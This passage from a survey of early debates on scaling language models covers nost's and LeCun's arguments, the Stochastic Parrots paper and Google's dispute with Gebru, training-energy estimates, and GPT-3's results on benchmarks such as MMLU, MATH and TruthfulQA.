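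The usual evidence for the fourth claim was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. But few-shot scores combine two abilities, identifying the task and doing it. Another blogger, janus, had found that when GPT-3 was given French to translate without examples, it often failed by not attempting a translation. For example, it would output a blank line or repeat the French. In those cases, GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples made it clear that translation was the task. A larger model may score better partly because it is better at identifying the task.

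GPT-3 also compared awkwardly with BERT-Large, an older model about one five-hundredth its size. After extra training on each task, BERT-Large did about as well on most of them as GPT-3 did from a prompt. Nost concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot results showed, or the extra size had added surprisingly little, but prompting alone could not show which was true.

According to nost, scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making those abilities more dependable. This is partly because of the training penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token. Raising *p* from 1% to 2% cuts the penalty by 0.69, while raising it from 80% to 81% cuts it by only about 0.01. Training therefore rewards a model for becoming passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything, and a fairly small model can already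 do a little of almost everything. Larger models write for longer before making an absurd mistake, but their mistakes are just as absurd. In one of nost's samples, GPT-3 reproduced an encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film, then invented a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in hospital, and ended with a cheerful film review.

From this, nost predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes "a little less often", and that future models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. By the time the essay appeared, nost no longer fully endorsed it. In preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, performance improved smoothly with model size on two tasks and jumped at around 100 billion parameters on two others. When writing the draft, nost had known of only one such jump, in GPT-3's arithmetic.

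Even if nost was right that scale mainly makes abilities more dependable, greater dependability can make new kinds of work possible, because errors accumulate over long tasks. A model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy per step, but gains no new single-step ability, raises its chance of completing a 20-step task without a mistake from about 12% to about 82%.

### How to recognise a dead end

Scaling would most clearly be a dead end if prediction error stopped falling as developers added computing power and data. GPT-3 showed no sign of this. The error might also keep falling while the model got no better at reasoning or at unfamiliar tasks, which is what the moon comparison implies. Detecting that would require tests that measure those abilities well, and Mitchell and nost both argued that the usual tests did not. A third possibility is that scaling would work in principle but cost too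 much.

Prediction error is a poor guide to how much or how little a model has improved. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a model that guesses at random whether to call Janelle "he" or "she". Always getting it right would lower the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference. The essay concludes that the last small reductions in error require the most intelligence, so they might bring the largest gains. It estimates that another thousandfold increase in computing power would cut the error from 1.73 to 1.24, but its answer to what a model would learn from such a drop is "I don't know".

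The same essay challenged people who were sure that general intelligence was nowhere near to name a "specific task" or "specific number" that would change their minds. The challenge was fair, and neither LeCun's post nor Mitchell's paper met it. LeCun's claim is especially hard to test because he did not say what would count as a completely different approach. Later developers kept the language model and added images or training by reward, and people could disagree about whether this was the old route or a new one.

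### World models and compounding errors

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun explained in more detail why he thought models that produce one token after another would not lead to superhuman intelligence. He named four essential abilities: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He said language models had none of these or had them only in a very primitive form.

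LeCun used "understanding the world" to mean having a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action, so a system can simulate actions before choosing one. Planning a trip from New York to Paris also requires several levels of detail. The traveller has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means leaving the office, and nobody could plan the whole journey as a series of muscle movements. LeCun said nobody knew how to train a machine to learn the right levels for itself.

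LeCun thought it very unlikely that a system could build a good world model by predicting words, because text contains too little information. He and Jake Browning had argued in an earlier essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*, that the limitation lies in language itself. IKEA's assembly instructions, for example, use only pictures. Unlike Bender and Koller, LeCun and Browning accepted that text contains some knowledge of the world, but they objected that it was only a small part. Whether that part is enough depends on the task. Fridman also pointed out that LeCun's reasoning, applied a few years earlier, would have wrongly ruled out things that language models could already do. LeCun agreed that the effect of scale had been a surprise, but thought that the models' fluency was fooling people.

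The interview also includes a mathematical argument, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces. Each time a model produces a token, there is some probability *e* that the token takes it outside the set of reasonable answers. If the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still reasonable at the end is

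(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, the probability of a good answer is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A model that goes wrong on only one token in a hundred would almost never produce a good answer of roughly 375 words. But the probability rises to 61% if *e* falls to 0.001, and to 95% if it falls to 0.0001. The formula shows that long answers require a very low error rate, but it doesn't show that larger models cannot reach one.

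LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". A model might have no chance of error on nine questions out of ten and a 10% chance per token on the tenth, which it doesn't understand. Its average error rate would be 1% per token, but about 90% of its 500-token answers would contain no errors, because all the errors would be in answers to the questions it didn't understand.

The assumption that no error is ever repaired matters just as much. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track. The probability of being on track then settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the text gets. People also make mistakes as they write one word after another, but they notice many of them and go back to fix them.

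GPT-3 was not good at recovering from mistakes, because the most likely continuation of a document containing a foolish statement may well be another foolish statement. Nost compared this to a student who makes one mistake in a mathematics test and then repeats it throughout, to stay in character. The assumption that a model never recovers was therefore often roughly right for the GPT-3 of 2020. But it describes one model's behaviour, which developers can change by training a model to check its work. LeCun himself mentioned a partial remedy, training models further on good answers to common questions. He guessed that this might cover 80% of what people ask, but said it left an enormous set of other prompts.

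## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper (December 2020–March 2021)

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked what harm and expense ever larger language models bring, who bears them, and whether anyone needs bigger models. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell asked a different question, whether such models would lead to general intelligence. The paper gave sceptics their most famous phrase, although it is mostly about harm and contains no prediction about general intelligence.

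### The dispute at Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, was known for showing that facial recognition worked less well on women and people of colour. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, traces the paper to September 2020, when Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 colleagues had met to discuss large language models without inviting their team. Gebru asked Emily Bender, co-author of the octopus paper, whether she had written about the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender recruited a graduate student, and Gebru recruited Mitchell and three others from her team.

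In late November, after the group had submitted the paper to a conference, the Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections but was not allowed to send it to her. By Gebru's account, the objections were that the paper was too bleak and that Google had designed its own uses of these models to avoid the problems. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. On 2 December Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately, citing parts of that email.

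Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints an email from each side. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the group had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He added that the paper ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing began, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and had heard no objection for two months. Both sides agree that she set conditions for staying. But "resigned" is an incomplete description, because she had proposed to leave later and Google ended her employment at once.

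MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some work on smaller models and on measuring bias. It also quoted Google researcher Nicolas Le Roux, who said the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

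The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. In February Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had taken confidential documents. Simonite's sources inside the company said she had used a script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination. The paper came out in March 2021 under the names Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In her later slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), Bender gives Mitchell's real name and also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

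### Energy and money

Bender and colleagues took their main figures for carbon emissions and computing costs from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others. Strubell's team examined neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs to find a good one. They estimated that one such search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also estimated that using the search to improve English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares machine translations with human ones, added $150,000 in computing costs.

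Bender and colleagues were especially concerned that the environmental harm from large language models would fall on people unlikely to benefit from them. Climate change threatens the Maldives and contributes to floods like the ones that had just affected 800,000 people in Sudan, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The expense of training large models also keeps poorer researchers out of the field.

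Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) found in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimated 284. Strubell's team had assumed that the program tested every design on the full-size task, but it had used a small substitute task. This misunderstanding alone made the estimate about 19 times too high, and Google's efficient chips and data centre explain the rest. The $150,000 figure came from the same kind of search, so it was presumably too high as well. Dividing it by 19 gives about $8,000. Developers also don't repeat the search for each new model. One Google chatbot that reused the resulting design saved about 15 times the emissions of the search.

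Most of the people behind this correction, including Dean, worked at Google, so the company had an interest in the result. But they had access to the details of the search, which Strubell's team had to infer from a published paper. The correction appeared in April 2021, a month after the conference, so Bender's group could not have cited it.

Patterson and colleagues also estimated the cost of training GPT-3. OpenAI used 10,000 chips for 14.8 days, at an average of 330 watts each, with a further 10% for cooling and other overheads:

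10,000 × 14.8 × 24 hours × 0.33 kW × 1.1 ≈ 1,290,000 kWh

At the American average of 0.429 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, this comes to the paper's figure of 552 tonnes. That is about as much as a full passenger jet emits on three return flights between San Francisco and New York, or as 110 average people emit in a year. The true figure depends on the electricity supply of Microsoft's data centre, but Patterson's team had only the national average.

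The best-known number in the Stochastic Parrots paper was far too high for the search it described, but too low for GPT-3, the kind of model that worried Bender's group. The group also noted that running a widely used model may take much more energy than training it, and Patterson's team cites an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that running models accounts for 80–90% of machine-learning work. None of this bears on how soon general intelligence might arrive, unless the expense eventually stops developers from building larger models.

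### Training data that nobody can document

Bender and colleagues next argue that a huge collection of web text is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3's training data by how closely they resembled a reference set, which included pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men, and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's editors, between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls.

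Filtering can make this worse. Google's filtered collection of web text excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages where gay and transgender people use such words about themselves. Models may also preserve old attitudes, because social movements change the language faster than developers retrain. Bender's group doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up.

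"Stochastic Parrots" concluded that the training text over-represents the views of dominant groups, including white supremacist and misogynistic views, compared with the general population. Its statistics are good evidence of who writes online but weaker evidence about those views, because age and sex don't reveal what a person thinks. The paper has more direct evidence that models pick up bias. Google's earlier language model BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and models like GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

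"Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the problem that arises when developers assemble a collection of text without recording what is in it, and the collection is then too large to document afterwards. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as can be documented within that budget.

Bender's group wanted training data documented mainly so that people could hold developers to account, but documentation also helps people judge what a model can do. Chollet suspected that GPT-3 was matching supposedly new tasks to ones in its training data, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI had not published the data.

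### Leaderboards and understanding

"Stochastic Parrots" then turns from harm to the models' effects on research. After BERT set records on several tests of language understanding in 2018, many researchers tried to beat those records or wrote harder tests for the next model. In a sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018, about 26% cited BERT. Bender and colleagues thought this effort came at the expense of approaches that try to capture meaning, and of methods that work with small, carefully chosen data sets in more languages.

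"Stochastic Parrots" states flatly that no language understanding takes place when models do tests designed to measure it. It cites experiments in which other researchers removed accidental clues from test questions and showed that models had been relying on them, as well as Bender and Koller's argument that text alone does not contain meaning. The experiments are a good reason to distrust particular tests, but they don't show that a model that exploits clues on one test understands nothing at all, or that a larger model would need the same clues.

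From this, "Stochastic Parrots" concludes that it is "far from clear" whether beating such tests brings general language understanding any closer. This is the closest the paper comes to a forecast about AI's future. It gives no date for a machine that understands language, does not say that one is impossible, and does not discuss AGI. It does expect developers to keep building larger models as long as size improves performance.

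The complaint about wasted effort also depends on a comparison that the paper does not make. The field lost much through its interest in large models only if the neglected approaches would have led to understanding sooner.

### Two claims in one phrase

People make sense of a text by guessing what its writer knows and wants to say, even when they have never met the writer. Bender and colleagues argue that readers do the same with a model's output, and so supply part of the coherence they find in it. One of their examples is GPT-3's detailed biography of the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, which reads as though a well-informed person had written it.

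"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means involving chance.

The definition combines two claims, that a model stitches its text together and that it does not know what the text means, and either could be true without the other. A tourist with a phrasebook stitches together ready-made phrases but knows roughly what they mean, while a program could compose sentences quite unlike anything in its training data with no idea what they are about. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing a model's output with its training data or by examining the network, as some later did. The second relies heavily on Bender and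 Koller's definition of meaning, so original sentences would not refute it.

"Stochastic Parrots" reports no experiment testing its claim that language models stitch together sequences of words from their training data. It also argues that a model's text cannot reflect an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument is reasonable for intentions but much weaker for a model of the world, because text contains clues to how things are, as Julian Michael argued against Bender and Koller.

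Most of the paper's case depends on neither claim. A model that understood every word would use just as much electricity in training, and its developers could still train it on biased, undocumented text. According to the paper, extremists would use such models to fill recruitment sites with fake supporters, and they would probably find a model that understood language more useful. Some of the harms do come from a lack of understanding. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", a mistake that a better translator would not have made.

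Bender's group also worried that synthetic text enters conversations without anyone being responsible for its truth. A law could make companies responsible for what their models write, and that law would work the same way whether or not the models understood the text.

### Early criticisms

In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the philosopher of science Michael Lissack attacked the December draft as advocacy presented as research. He complained that its assumptions were hidden and that it listed harms without weighing them against benefits. He counted twelve assumptions, including that an action is fair only if it also helps the worst-off, and that nothing can offset environmental harm.

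The point about benefits is fair. In the published paper, Bender's group asks researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks and discusses how better speech recognition could provide captions for deaf people, but does not try to estimate how large the benefits are. The charge of hidden advocacy is weaker against the final version, which openly uses the words "we advocate". The group also writes that most cloud computing companies still used energy from non-renewable sources and that renewable energy does some environmental harm too, but does not claim that environmental harm can never be offset. Lissack's comparison with Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented his data, is unfair because Bender's group presented no new data.

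Lissack nevertheless praised the group for asking whether bigger models were really better, and agreed that it was dangerous to pass off GPT-3's paragraphs as coherent thought. He also disclosed that he thought it was right that Gebru no longer worked at Google.

Yoav Goldberg's *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) was more sympathetic. Goldberg endorsed most of the published paper but thought it was wrong to focus on model size, as its title does, because a small model can also waste energy, learn from bad text and repeat slurs. He feared that people would conclude that small models were safe.

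Goldberg was right about energy. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, Google's Switch Transformer had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but took about a seventh of the energy to train, because it uses only a small part of its network for each token. But Goldberg went too far in writing that none of the paper's concerns was about size. The paper cites evidence that larger models are more likely to reveal personal information from their training data. When Gebru replied that "size" included the amount of data, Goldberg answered that the paper never explained why data could be too big. But it does, arguing that a dataset is too big when its makers can't afford to document it.

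Readers made a related point under his post. One, who signed as Mark, noted that a language model with only 100 parameters that could somehow write as well as GPT-3 would be far easier to understand, and that few researchers had the hardware to study the largest models.

Goldberg's other objection was political. He read the paper as saying that a language model should reflect the world as its authors wanted it to be, and thought it equally legitimate to model language as people use it. A program trained on text without slurs can't recognise one in an abusive message, and a historian may want a model that reproduces the prejudices of the past. Some readers replied that the paper only describes what may follow if someone publishes a model's abusive output, and does not say every model must be free of such language. Mark added that web text is not a faithful sample of how people use language.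 Goldberg later updated his post to allow for the milder reading, and said that people who read the paper that way probably agreed with most of what he had written. Another reader thought it odd to ask only this group to declare its assumptions, when most of the field worked on the unstated assumption that bigger is better.

### How the phrase became a label

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. Bender collects press coverage and translations on a web page, *Stochastic Parrots*. Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". According to the encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot*, AI sceptics use the term to mean that language models do not understand their own output, and the American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023.

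This use of the label keeps little of the original argument except the claim about meaning, and leaves out the points about energy, documentation and bias. People also apply it to systems like ChatGPT, although the paper described only models trained purely to predict text.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, complains that the phrase "stochastic parrot" covers several arguments with different implications, and that people keep using it after others have refuted the particular claim at issue. This fairly describes many debates about AI, partly because the original definition combined two claims. But refuting one claim doesn't refute the others. If a model composes sentences that resemble nothing in its training data, this is evidence against the claim about stitching, but it doesn't show whether the training data were biased.

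Bender herself has used the phrase as a general label. Bender (2024), in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a talk at Harvey Mudd College, applied it to chatbots built on large language models. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extended the point about readers supplying the meaning to cover the words people use for these systems. They objected to saying that a chatbot makes "mistakes" or answers questions, because this wording hides the limitations of what they called probabilistic automation systems. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objected to the term "artificial intelligence", arguing that it does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future.

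## GPT-3 on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning (2020–2021)

Standard tests showed how often GPT-3 failed on a fixed set of questions, which hand-written lists of its mistakes could not. Several also compared it with people and with smaller models of the same kind. Bender and colleagues, however, thought that researchers put too much effort into beating standard tests.

### Sums and sentence pairs

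OpenAI's own paper contained some of the earliest evidence of GPT-3's limits. Brown and colleagues tested it on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind and solved examples in the prompt. It got every two-digit addition right but only 10% of the five-digit ones. Floridi and Chiriatti later exposed the same weakness with an equation. GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly only 29% of the time and solved 21% of problems like 9 × (7 + 5).

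The team found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, and many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Accuracy depended heavily on model size. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of the other arithmetic problems.

GPT-3 did much worse at comparing two pieces of text. In one test, WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different senses in "river bank" and "savings bank". GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and guessing gives 50%. In another test, ANLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The examples were chosen to be hard for language models. All the smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance. GPT-3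 did little better overall, though in the third and last round of questions it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best specialised system.

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was partly responsible. GPT-3 processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it cannot use the second sentence when processing the first. They thought a model that processed text in both directions might do better.

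They also reported that GPT-3's longer texts repeated themselves, lost coherence and contained contradictions, and that the model had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It still set a record of 82.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, though some of the test's questions may have been in its training data. Marcus and Davis reported similar weaknesses three months later, so OpenAI and its critics agreed on many of the facts.

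The best models of 2025–2026 do sums of this size easily, and developers now rarely use WiC or ANLI to compare them.

### MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects

In September 2020, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced a much broader test, MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, many from practice exams, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The team estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the scores of the top 5% of real exam candidates where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

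GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was higher than the online workers' score but about half the experts'. It was below expert level in every subject. Its results were also uneven in a way a person's would not be. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and did better at college medicine (47%) than at elementary mathematics (30%). It could state the rule for the order of operations but calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

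GPT-3's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, differing from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects. It was 97.5% confident that a human body cell contains 23 chromosomes, when it contains 46, in 23 pairs. Many of its most confident mistakes were, like this one, correct answers to a slightly different question.

The three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, all scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU. These scores showed no clear benefit from size, but the next larger version did score higher. Extra training on answering questions also helped. UnifiedQA, which had such training and 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9%.

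Hendrycks and his co-authors were unsure whether scaling would be enough. By estimates at the time, a model ten times larger needed about five times more text, and people write far less about obscure subjects than about everyday life. Extra text on a subject did not help much either. After further training on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, a small model got only 36.1% on professional law.

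By 2025 the best models scored about 90% on MMLU, roughly the estimated expert level.

### MATH and the forecasters

In March 2021, much the same team introduced a harder test, MATH, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021). It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs of marbles can be chosen from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. (The answer is seven.) The final answer has to match the correct one exactly, so guessing scores almost nothing.

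Six university students had an hour to solve 20 problems from MATH without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. GPT-3 got 5.2%, even with eight solved problems in its prompt. The best model in the paper was the largest GPT-2, which scored 6.9% after training on millions of mathematics exercises and then on MATH's practice problems.

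The paper estimates by extrapolation that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% if accuracy kept rising with size at the same rate. The GPT-2 results are enough to reproduce this figure. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. Gaining another 33 points at that rate would take about 26 more tenfold increases, although the trend was observed over little more than one.

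The team concluded that "simply increasing budgets and model parameter counts will be impractical" if the trend continued, and that strong results would probably require new algorithms. When they had GPT-2 write out its working before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They guessed that early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution, and thought written working might help once models became more reliable.

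Jacob Steinhardt, one of the authors, then paid professional forecasters to predict future scores and published the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). In the summer of 2021, they expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and to pass 50% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that their forecasts were so high. But the best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, from a result released that day. The MMLU score was also higher than expected, at about 68% compared with a forecast of 57.1%.

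These forecasters might have been careless, or the website might have stopped them from expressing enough uncertainty. Steinhardt checked this against a separate forecast he had commissioned from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which gave about a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026. Progress on recognising deliberately altered images was slower than the forecasters had predicted, so they had not underestimated progress in every area. One reader thought they should have allowed for a wider range of MATH scores, since researchers had tried so few methods on the test.

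The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, and it wrote out its working many times and gave the most common answer. Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly say that this score took more than extra parameters. But it still came from a language model, and their extrapolation had required about 10^23 times as many parameters as Minerva had.

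The best MATH score had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Barnett's forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Researchers have since moved to harder tests such as *MathNet* (2026), a collection of Olympiad-level problems on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI.

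### TruthfulQA: when larger models do worse

On most tests, larger models did better than smaller ones, or at least no worse. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for questions on which larger models would do worse. They reasoned that a model trained to predict web text will learn popular falsehoods because people often write them, and that a better predictor will learn them more thoroughly. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck.

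The test has 817 questions on health, law, conspiracy theories and 35 other topics. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions with the most helpful prompt. The human figure is 94%, but it comes from one person, who answered 250 questions with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which GPT-3 gave 21% of the time and the person 87%.

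The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family of models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. This is partly because small models often say too little to be wrong. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they couldn't avoid the question. No model did significantly better than chance on that version.

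The choice of questions is another possible explanation. Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of them by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, which was bound to lower its score. But the other family showed the same trend, even though the questions had not been filtered against it. Lin and colleagues also turned a set of questions into ordinary trivia with the same form by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on those, so the form of the questions was probably not the main problem.

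Lin and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was a less promising way to make models truthful than further training with a goal other than imitating the web. This argument against scaling is stronger than the one from MATH because it explains the trend as well as measuring it. However, it applies only to questions where a false answer is common in the training text, and the remedy adds to language models rather than replacing them. Developers soon adopted that remedy by training models on people's judgements of their answers. They now rarely report TruthfulQA scores for their leading models, so there is no good figure for 2025–2026.

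### Many questions about one story

These tests mostly use short, unrelated questions. *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?* (Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss, 2021) instead uses a single newspaper story and varies only the questions. Douglas Summers-Stay, who had run Marcus and Davis's prompts, wrote it with two colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had proposed the story in 1976 as a target for programs that understand language. In the story, robbers push a furniture salesman, Mr Hug, down a lift shaft and try to crush him with the lift because they are dissatisfied with the $1,200 he has given them.

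A version of GPT-3 with extra training on following instructions answered 21 of McCarthy's 25 questions correctly, though five of its answers were debatable. The original GPT-3 got 15, as did a model with about 1.3 billion parameters. A model with about 6.7 billion got 17. On this test, extra training seems to have helped more than size, although 25 questions are too few to show small differences.

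The team then added questions of their own. GPT-3 explained the characters' thoughts and feelings well. Asked what would have happened if Mr Hug had been Superman, it answered sensibly that he would have flown out of the shaft. It also did well on many questions about things that writers leave out because readers already know them. Some researchers had argued that, for this reason, a system could never learn such things from text alone.

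GPT-3 was bad at questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The team told it that the story took place in 1975, when Mr Hug was 61, and it gave his age in 2020 as 91 instead of 106. It also accepted false premises. When the team asked why there was an aeroplane in the furniture shop, it answered that the aeroplane was a display. An instruction to say when there was not enough information fixed its answers to all the questions of this kind, but it then refused to speculate on most of the "what if" questions and sometimes answered that it did not know things that were in the story.

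Summers-Stay and colleagues thought that a little more training might fix GPT-3's errors on the trick questions, but that better reasoning would probably take "a much larger model or changes to the underlying architecture". The test is too small for developers to use on the leading models of 2025–2026, which would probably answer most of it correctly.

### Analogies between strings of letters

The evidence on analogies is more mixed. In the GPT-3 paper, the model correctly answered 65.2% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The average applicant scored 57%, and guessing gives 20%. But these questions depend heavily on vocabulary, and language models have large vocabularies.

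Letter-string puzzles require almost no knowledge. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people say *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented these puzzles, and Melanie Mitchell worked with him on a program to solve them. Mitchell tried some on GPT-3 in August 2020. It could often solve simple ones after seeing examples, but it was unreliable when the puzzle required adapting the rule.

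A larger study came to a more favourable conclusion. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave new letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and GPT-3 did better overall. The university announced the result under the headline *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*. The main results are for a later version of GPT-3 with additional training, so they do not contradict what Mitchell saw in 2020.

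Critics suspected that the model had learned patterns in the ordinary alphabet rather than how to reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the puzzles so that the letters moved by a larger step, and then also replaced the alphabet with an invented one. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply on most types of puzzle, while people still did well. Its accuracy didn't fall in the same way on puzzles that involved removing a repeated letter, which don't require knowing the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern when they compared several GPT models with people on altered puzzles.

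This is good evidence that GPT-3's success was narrower than the headline suggested, and it fits Chollet's complaint about skill without the ability to adapt. It is weaker evidence that the model could not reason by analogy at all. Webb and his co-authors replied in 2024 that the altered puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, and that GPT-4 could solve them when allowed to write and run code. None of these studies tested the reasoning models of 2025–2026.

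### From "not yet" to "not by this method"

GPT-3's low scores were good evidence that language models had not yet reached human level at mathematics, law or telling truth from superstition, but they could not show that larger models would fail too. That depended on how scores changed with model size, which varied by test. As models grew, arithmetic scores rose enormously, MMLU scores improved only with the largest model, MATH scores barely rose, and TruthfulQA scores fell.

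Even a measured trend was a risky basis for a forecast. Results on MMLU show that a score can stay at chance through several increases in model size and then jump, perhaps partly because a test marked only right or wrong gives no credit for getting closer. Extrapolating from model size also assumes that everything else stays constant, but developers changed other things too. The conclusions about MATH and TruthfulQA applied only to increasing model size, and both papers suggested looking for other ways to improve. On MATH, that search raised the best score from 6.9% to 50.3% in about fifteen months.

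## How much language a child hears and how much GPT-3 read (2020–2026)

Tests like MMLU measured how well GPT-3 answered questions but not how much training text it had needed to do so. It was trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a child hears by early adolescence. Critics have taken this as a sign that language models learn differently from people or are poor models of the human mind. It can also seem like evidence that general intelligence is far off.

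### Working out the ratio

GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 225 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day about 5,000 years. Some authors instead use 500 billion tokens, the size of the whole collection, but GPT-3 was trained on only part of it. By the figures in Brown and colleagues' paper, training covered less than half of the filtered web pages but went through Wikipedia more than three times. About a fifth of the 300 billion tokens were repeats.

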